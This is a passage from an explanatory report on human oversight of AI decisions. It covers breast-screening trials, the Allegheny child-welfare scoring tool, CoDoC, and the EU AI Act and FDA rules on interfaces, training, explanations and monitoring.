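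Interval cancer rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93, according to HealthDay (2026). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. A rough calculation from these counts gives a plausible range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, points out that the observed fall of 12% was not statistically significant.

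Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, works out at about 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. The ASCO Post reports that specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Screening with AI had higher sensitivity and found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so probably not all of the extra cancers would soon have caused symptoms. Some may be cancers that the next screening would have found, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and some of the gap may be due to chance. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive rather than confined to the milk ducts or lobules, and there was no increase in the least aggressive kind of duct cancer. This suggests earlier detection rather than needless diagnosis, but later screening rounds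 will give better evidence.

All the reading took place at one Swedish unit, with one AI product, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Lång and colleagues acknowledge that less experienced readers might not do as well on their own.

### PRAIM: normal tags and a safety net

The PRAIM study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists read every scan independently, so the AI did not decide how many people read it. If either found a scan suspicious, a group of radiologists discussed it before deciding whether to recall the woman.

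The AI, from the German company Vara, scored scans from 0 to 1. Vara had used older German scans to set two thresholds, one to tag about 60% of scans as normal and the other to flag the most suspicious 1.5%. The software showed no result for the scans in between. Of these services, it comes closest to hiding the AI's answer when its confidence is low, though a radiologist could infer from a missing "normal" tag that the AI had not rated the scan as clearly normal.

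Radiologists saw normal tags before they opened a scan, but suspicious scans carried no warning. The "safety net" showed an alert only if a radiologist called a suspicious scan clear. It then highlighted the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. Radiologists changed their answer after 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right.

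This is a two-step workflow in which the AI issues an alert only when its assessment differs strongly from the radiologist's. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who committed to an answer first became more willing to accept wrong advice. PRAIM's radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, so they were at least not accepting them automatically. They were also specialists, and the alert showed them where to look.

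They sometimes overrode the normal tags too. In the AI group, they sent 8,032 scans tagged normal to a group discussion and recalled 1,905 of the women, of whom 20 had cancer. That is one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every 7 in the AI group as a whole. The overrides led to the detection of cancers that full delegation would have missed, but also sent many healthy women for more tests.

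### How radiologists' choices affected PRAIM's results

Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use Vara's viewer or their old one, so assignment to the AI group was not random. A scan counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer. Some radiologists read the scans tagged normal in Vara's viewer, then went back to the old one for the rest.

The interface was part of the reason. For much of the study, Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images of a woman's breasts at once, though doing so helps with suspicious scans. Notes made in one viewer did not display properly in another, which was awkward in group discussions. Leaving the viewer also switched off the safety net, so radiologists saw no alerts for the 3,140 scans in the comparison group that the AI considered suspicious enough for one.

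Eisemann and colleagues learned of this habit from feedback sessions during the study and had to change their analysis. They gave the most weight to scans that could about equally well have ended up in either group, judging by which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. The adjustment matters a great deal:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
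| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjusted rise in cancers found is 17.6%, with a plausible range of 5.7% to 30.8%. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other methods. Still, the claim that AI did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment, whereas MASAI compared randomly assigned groups. Some PRAIM authors are affiliated with Vara.

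More than half of the adjusted increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had no interval-cancer results, which could have shown whether the extra diagnoses helped.

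Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened under true delegation, with the AI clearing every normal-tagged scan without a radiologist. This would have removed 56.7% of the readings. Compared with ordinary reading, the recall rate would have fallen by 15% and the number of cancers found would have risen by 16.7%, almost as much as before.

The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did in the study. But cancer would be much more common among those scans, at about 16 per 1,000 women instead of 6, and the easy scans would be gone. The calculation also counts only the cancers that radiologists found among scans the AI tagged as normal, which they typically read in 16 seconds each. Cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed would not appear in the figures until later.

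### CoDoC: delegation on archived cases

CoDoC, a system that Google DeepMind (2023) announced with Google Research, comes closer to the full rule. It uses past cases to learn when the AI is more reliable than the usual clinical process. For each new case, it either accepts the AI's answer or defers to the clinicians. On archived mammograms from a UK screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than two radiologists with a further opinion when they disagreed, and missed the same share of cancers.

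Google DeepMind describes the medical setting for CoDoC as hypothetical. The clinicians had already read the scans as part of their ordinary work, so CoDoC could not change what they saw or how they behaved. The result shows that the AI's and the clinicians' strengths differed enough for a good rule to make use of them, but not whether radiologists would read as well if they received only the deferred scans, with or without being told the scans were deferred. There still seems to be no published trial of CoDoC in a working service.

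### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at Allegheny County's hotline decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, a tool used public records to estimate the risk to each child and showed staff a score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home reached 18, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the call.

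This rule is closer to delegation than ordinary advice is, because the tool's answer stands unless a supervisor agrees to reject it. Staff still investigated only 66% of the calls labelled mandatory, but they did take the tool into account. Among calls that the model would rate as mandatory, they investigated 58% before launch and 71% afterwards.

A software fault then made some scores wrong. Certain database searches returned zeros, so the tool missed parts of some families' histories. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those that staff had seen. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. After visiting the families, social workers accepted 15% of the others for services and more than half of those whose score had been too low, which supported the staff's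 choices.

Scores that were too high caused more trouble. Staff investigated 57% of the calls wrongly given the mandatory label, compared with about 45% of all calls. Those families may have been at above-average risk anyway, so the label may not explain the whole difference. But staff needed a supervisor's approval to override the label, which made mistaken labels harder to correct.

Staff may never have noticed the fault. They had heard the call and could open the family's full records, which still held the correct history. Anyone who relied partly on those sources would lean towards the right decision without knowing the score was wrong. A radiologist who judges the same image as the AI has less of this protection, because whatever misled the AI may mislead her too.

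De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the records was a key reason for the good results. They also note that staff had learned the job before the tool arrived, and ask whether new recruits would do as well. The tool gave no explanations. The researchers suggest that a list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the false zeros, but that staff might instead have trusted the list and stopped opening the records, which would have made the errors more harmful. They could not test either possibility, because they studied past decisions and had no control over the screen or the training.

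The results date from 2016 and 2017. Content moderation would be a better test of delegation, but there seems to be no recent public study of a platform that covers what moderators saw, how they were trained and how accurate the combined decisions were.

### The same AI in different workflows

None of these studies varied the interface, training, monitoring or explanations while keeping the AI the same. MASAI and PRAIM compared reading with AI to reading without it. In Allegheny County, the fault changed the scores while the screen and the staff's training stayed the same, which is almost the reverse of the comparison needed to test these conditions.

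Comparisons between studies are slightly more informative. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* examined a Spanish screening programme that used the same version of Transpara as MASAI, but two radiologists read every scan and could see the AI's findings from the start. Hernström and colleagues report that, on ordinary mammograms, the programme's cancer detection rate rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women and its recall rate from 6.2% to 6.6%, with no reduction in readings. The rise in detection was similar to MASAI's for women of the same age.

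This is only weak evidence that hiding the marks until after a first look makes little difference, because the Spanish programme also had different radiologists, machines and patients, and it compared its results with those of earlier patients instead of a randomised group. Any of these differences could have hidden an effect of the interface.

Hernström and colleagues face the same problem when they compare MASAI with two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which AI increased cancer detection by only 4–5%. They suggest that the AI software or how it fitted into the work could explain MASAI's larger increase. Because both differed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

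The Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used the same AI while comparing different combinations of readers. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. Two radiologists plus the AI also did better than the usual pair, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. These comparisons show that screening results depend on whose readings count. They did not test training or explanations, and the radiologists in every combination had read without seeing the AI's results.

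MASAI and PRAIM therefore show that a whole package of software, staff, screens and safeguards can work, but not which parts it needed. If radiologists in MASAI had seen no marks on suspicious areas, the trial might have found just as many cancers or far fewer. MASAI showed radiologists a high risk score from the start, while PRAIM withheld the software's warning until they had decided. Both found more cancers than ordinary reading, so neither way of flagging suspicious scans can be essential. The results don't show that training was unnecessary in MASAI, because radiologists may have received some that the papers don't mention.

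These studies also can't establish complementarity, because neither MASAI nor PRAIM had a group in which the AI made every decision.

Testing one condition directly by counting cancers would require a very large trial. If a new interface raised detection by a tenth, from 6.4 to 7.0 per 1,000 women, a trial would need about 256,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Its total enrollment would be almost five times MASAI's. A test of how radiologists respond to the AI could be much smaller. PRAIM's radiologists accepted 48% of safety-net alerts, and detecting a rise to 58% would take about 390 alerts per group, or roughly 45,000 women at PRAIM's alert rate. The service would then have to follow those women for several years to learn whether radiologists had accepted the right alerts.

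## Laws and official guidance

Lawmakers have written rules on all four conditions without trials showing how much each one matters. The most detailed are in the European Union's AI Act, which places separate duties on providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. In the hospital example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

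Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Annex I lists product-safety laws, including the one on medical devices. AI in products covered by those laws is generally high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. An AI that reads chest X-rays would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device.

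The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products.

| Condition | Article of the AI Act | Who has the duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
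| Interface design | 14: tools for overseeing, overriding and stopping the AI | Providers | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| User training | 4: support for staff's AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system | February 2025, reworded July 2026 |
| User training | 26: competent, trained overseers | Deployers | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Explanations | 13: information for interpreting the AI's output | Providers | December 2027 or August 2028 |
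| Explanations | 86: explanation for a person affected by a decision | Deployers | August 2026 on paper |
| Performance monitoring | 26: monitoring during use | Deployers | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Performance monitoring | 72: monitoring after sale | Providers | August 2026 on paper |

The postponement does not cover Articles 72 and 86, so they have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But both concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems is postponed, so the two articles may have little practical effect before December 2027.

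If a company sold the first unit of an AI model before the relevant date, the European Union lets it keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include those in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could discourage repairs, because if retraining an AI to correct for drift counted as a significant change, the company would have to make the whole system comply with the Act.

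By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must also identify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, so that it can limit some of the AI Act's duties for Annex I products. The duties it can limit include those in Articles 13 and 14 but not those in Article 26, so a hospital would keep its own duties.

### Information for deployers and for the people affected

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply clear instructions that state the accuracy deployers can expect. A provider might report only overall accuracy, but staff who can copy or override the system's answers need separate figures for the cases it keeps and the cases it defers. Article 13 does not specifically require a breakdown by confidence,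 so a deployer such as a hospital may have to ask for one in its contract with the provider.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes that the right covers decisions based on systems listed in Annex III. A rejected job applicant could use it, but a patient could not if the AI that read their X-ray is high-risk only as a medical device.

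This explanation comes after the decision, so it can't help staff decide whether to accept the AI's answer in that case, but it can help the person affected find and challenge a mistake. The duty is harder to fulfil when the AI handles a case alone, because no member of staff has considered it and can explain the outcome. The employer would have to reconstruct the reasons from the AI, and a language model's written reasons may not show how it reached its answer.

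### The power to override

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that human overseers can understand each system's limits and interpret its output. Overseers must also be able to stop the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation". They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

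The EU AI Act does not generally require a person to check every answer. Oversight has to suit the risks, the AI's autonomy and the setting, which leaves room for using a confidence threshold to choose which answers a person checks. But when a system identifies people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control. EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. This could apply to some cases that the AI decides without referring them to a person.

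If nobody can open the cases the AI keeps, the service would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that people be able to override the AI in any situation. To comply, a hospital would probably have to let its radiologists open those cases, and the service's accuracy would then depend on which of the AI's answers they changed.

On a yes-or-no question, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. In the worked example, only 29% were right, so the service gave 237 fewer correct answers than it would have without overrides. If 60% had been right, it would have given about 115 more. An inspector who checked only that staff had an override button and how often they used it could not distinguish between these two cases.

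The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides and using patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring and training. This would help if the records included the correct answers.

Making people aware of automation bias may not change their behaviour. In the Wikipedia experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, people who had written an accurate rule for using the AI often ignored that rule. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's awareness duty is difficult to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour.

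### Literacy and training

Article 4 covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, suited to people's knowledge and to how they will use the AI. Under the new text, providers and deployers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

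For high-risk systems, Article 26 goes further than Article 4 by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Neither article specifies what training should cover or how well staff should perform afterwards. A general AI course could count towards meeting Article 4, though AI literacy had no reliable effect on delegation in the multi-task experiment. Teaching people where the AI failed helped them spot traffic lights but not answer multiple-choice questions, so even specific training needs testing on the job.

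Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. A hospital would have to tell a radiologist that she will be subject to such a system, but this duty does not require it to teach her what a deferral means or how accurate the AI is on the scans it passes to her.

### Monitoring after launch

According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk AI systems and, if a risk appears, to inform the relevant parties and suspend use. Under Article 72, providers must follow a plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life. Some of that data may come from deployers.

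Neither article specifically requires an audit sample of the cases the AI keeps. Without one, the hospital could miss confident errors, and so could a provider that relies on the hospital's data. If nobody notices the risk from these errors, a duty to suspend the AI when a risk appears has no effect.

The Omnibus made these duties more flexible by removing the Commission's power to impose a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The Commission could still use the template to recommend checking kept cases at random.

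Eduverse puts the maximum fine for breaches of most operators' duties under these rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The threat of a fine gives a company a reason to carry out the required measures, but accuracy will improve only if those measures are effective at improving it.

### Decision support in the United States

In the United States, the rules for clinical software depend largely on whether it counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision-support software from that category. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued the current version on 29 January 2026 to replace one from three weeks earlier. Companies are legally bound by the Act's criteria but not by the guidance.

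Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA classes decision support software as "non-device" if it meets all of a set of criteria, and regulates the rest as medical devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the two criteria most relevant here. The software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and it must be intended to let her independently review the basis for them, so that she does not rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat a patient. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exclusion, so the X-ray AI would be a device regardless of what its screen showed.

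Software that suggests a treatment from a patient's written records might not count as a medical device if it only gives advice. If its confident answers took effect automatically, it would almost certainly count as one, because no professional would be reviewing them.

The FDA's recommendations cover information about both the software and the individual patient. Frier Levitt, a US law firm, reports that the software or its labelling should identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the company developed and validated the algorithm. An article in the National Law Review adds that the software should give the professional relevant facts about the patient and show what is known and unknown. A note that a test result is missing could alert the professional to a gap without revealing the AI's answer.

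Professionals also need time to review the reasons. In an emergency, a clinician may have a full explanation on screen but no time to read it. According to another article in the National Law Review, the FDA now considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it assesses whether independent review is possible.

The legal test still depends on what the software is intended to enable, so a company can meet it without showing that clinicians reject wrong recommendations. Experiments give reason to doubt that they will. In the 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps prevented few of the mistakes that faulty models caused. Giving clinicians better evidence about a patient might help more, but the company would have to test this.

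The FDA's device rules mainly concern the companies that make software, so training and local checks fall largely to hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance recommends role-specific training and continued monitoring of how AI tools perform locally. It fits the needs of a hospital that delegates decisions to AI better than the FDA's rules do, but it is voluntary.

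### Recommendations for delegating to AI agents

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks and may delegate parts of them to other agents or to people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for this delegation, in which an agent can receive authority and responsibility along with a task.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that people's trust in an AI should match its actual ability. Operators therefore need to have learned how well it performs, or to have an interface that presents its abilities in a form they can understand. They also need to know their own abilities, because sometimes they should do the task themselves. Tomašev and colleagues think explanations can help build trust but may not be reliable enough, or practical on a large scale.

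The framework calls for tighter control when an action is hard to reverse or its result is hard to check, even if the agent's confidence is high. An agent with a confidence of 0.95 might draft an email without approval but need permission to delete a database. The agent should also be able to ask for human verification when an instruction breaks no rule but is ambiguous in context.

Tomašev and colleagues also stress that one person can oversee only so many agents before becoming too tired or making too many errors. Similarly, when hospitals raise a threshold, the extra cases can make staff less accurate. The AI Act requires deployers to support their overseers but sets no workload limit.

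Like Ibrahim's list, the framework is a proposal that its authors did not test on people. It identifies what a delegation system should take into account but does not measure how much a better interface or more training would improve accuracy.

### Compliance without a gain in accuracy

A hospital could follow the EU rules and still gain almost nothing from delegation. In the worked example, staff who overrode and copied the AI's answers at random left the service barely more accurate than the AI alone. This could happen even if the staff had clear instructions, a training certificate, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, and the hospital monitored the AI as its instructions required.

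Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but it does not require the AI and its overseers to do better together than the AI would alone. The main American test of decision support is whether a professional can review a recommendation. None of these rules requires a service to show that people correct the AI's mistakes more often than they replace its right answers with wrong ones.

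They may still have benefits that this comparison leaves out. An override button lets someone stop an obvious error, instructions make it easier to hold a provider to its claims, and an explanation may help a job applicant challenge a decision. A stop button could also prevent a disaster too rare to affect average accuracy.

### The case for flexible duties

Lawmakers have good reason not to prescribe one design for every service, because a design that helps in one setting could harm patients in another. In experiments, a note saying that the AI had deferred improved people's judgement of wildlife photographs, but clinicians who saw a similar message still missed more treatments than they had without AI.

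The European Union loosened Article 4 of its AI Act partly because the stricter version added to the burden on smaller businesses. It also dropped the binding monitoring template so that providers could adapt their plans to their own organisation. Monitoring can also burden a small organisation. A clinic whose AI handles 200 cases a month itself would need to check all of them for almost six months to measure an accuracy near 86% to within 2 percentage points, and by then the AI or the clinic's patients might have changed.

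A fixed accuracy target for the AI could lower overall accuracy. Suppose a law required the AI in the worked example to be right on at least 90% of kept cases. The hospital could comply by raising its threshold from 0.719 to 0.80. Staff would then decide 6,000 of 10,000 cases instead of 4,380, and overall accuracy would fall from 79.8% to 79.1%. The target might still be worthwhile in services where errors on unreviewed cases are especially harmful.

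These arguments support letting services choose their own screens, courses and thresholds, but they are weaker as reasons not to ask services to measure the results. A small clinic could pool its audit cases with those of other clinics that use the same AI, or report a wider margin of error. The Commission could use its voluntary template to ask for accuracy on kept and deferred cases and the number of right and wrong overrides, without setting targets.
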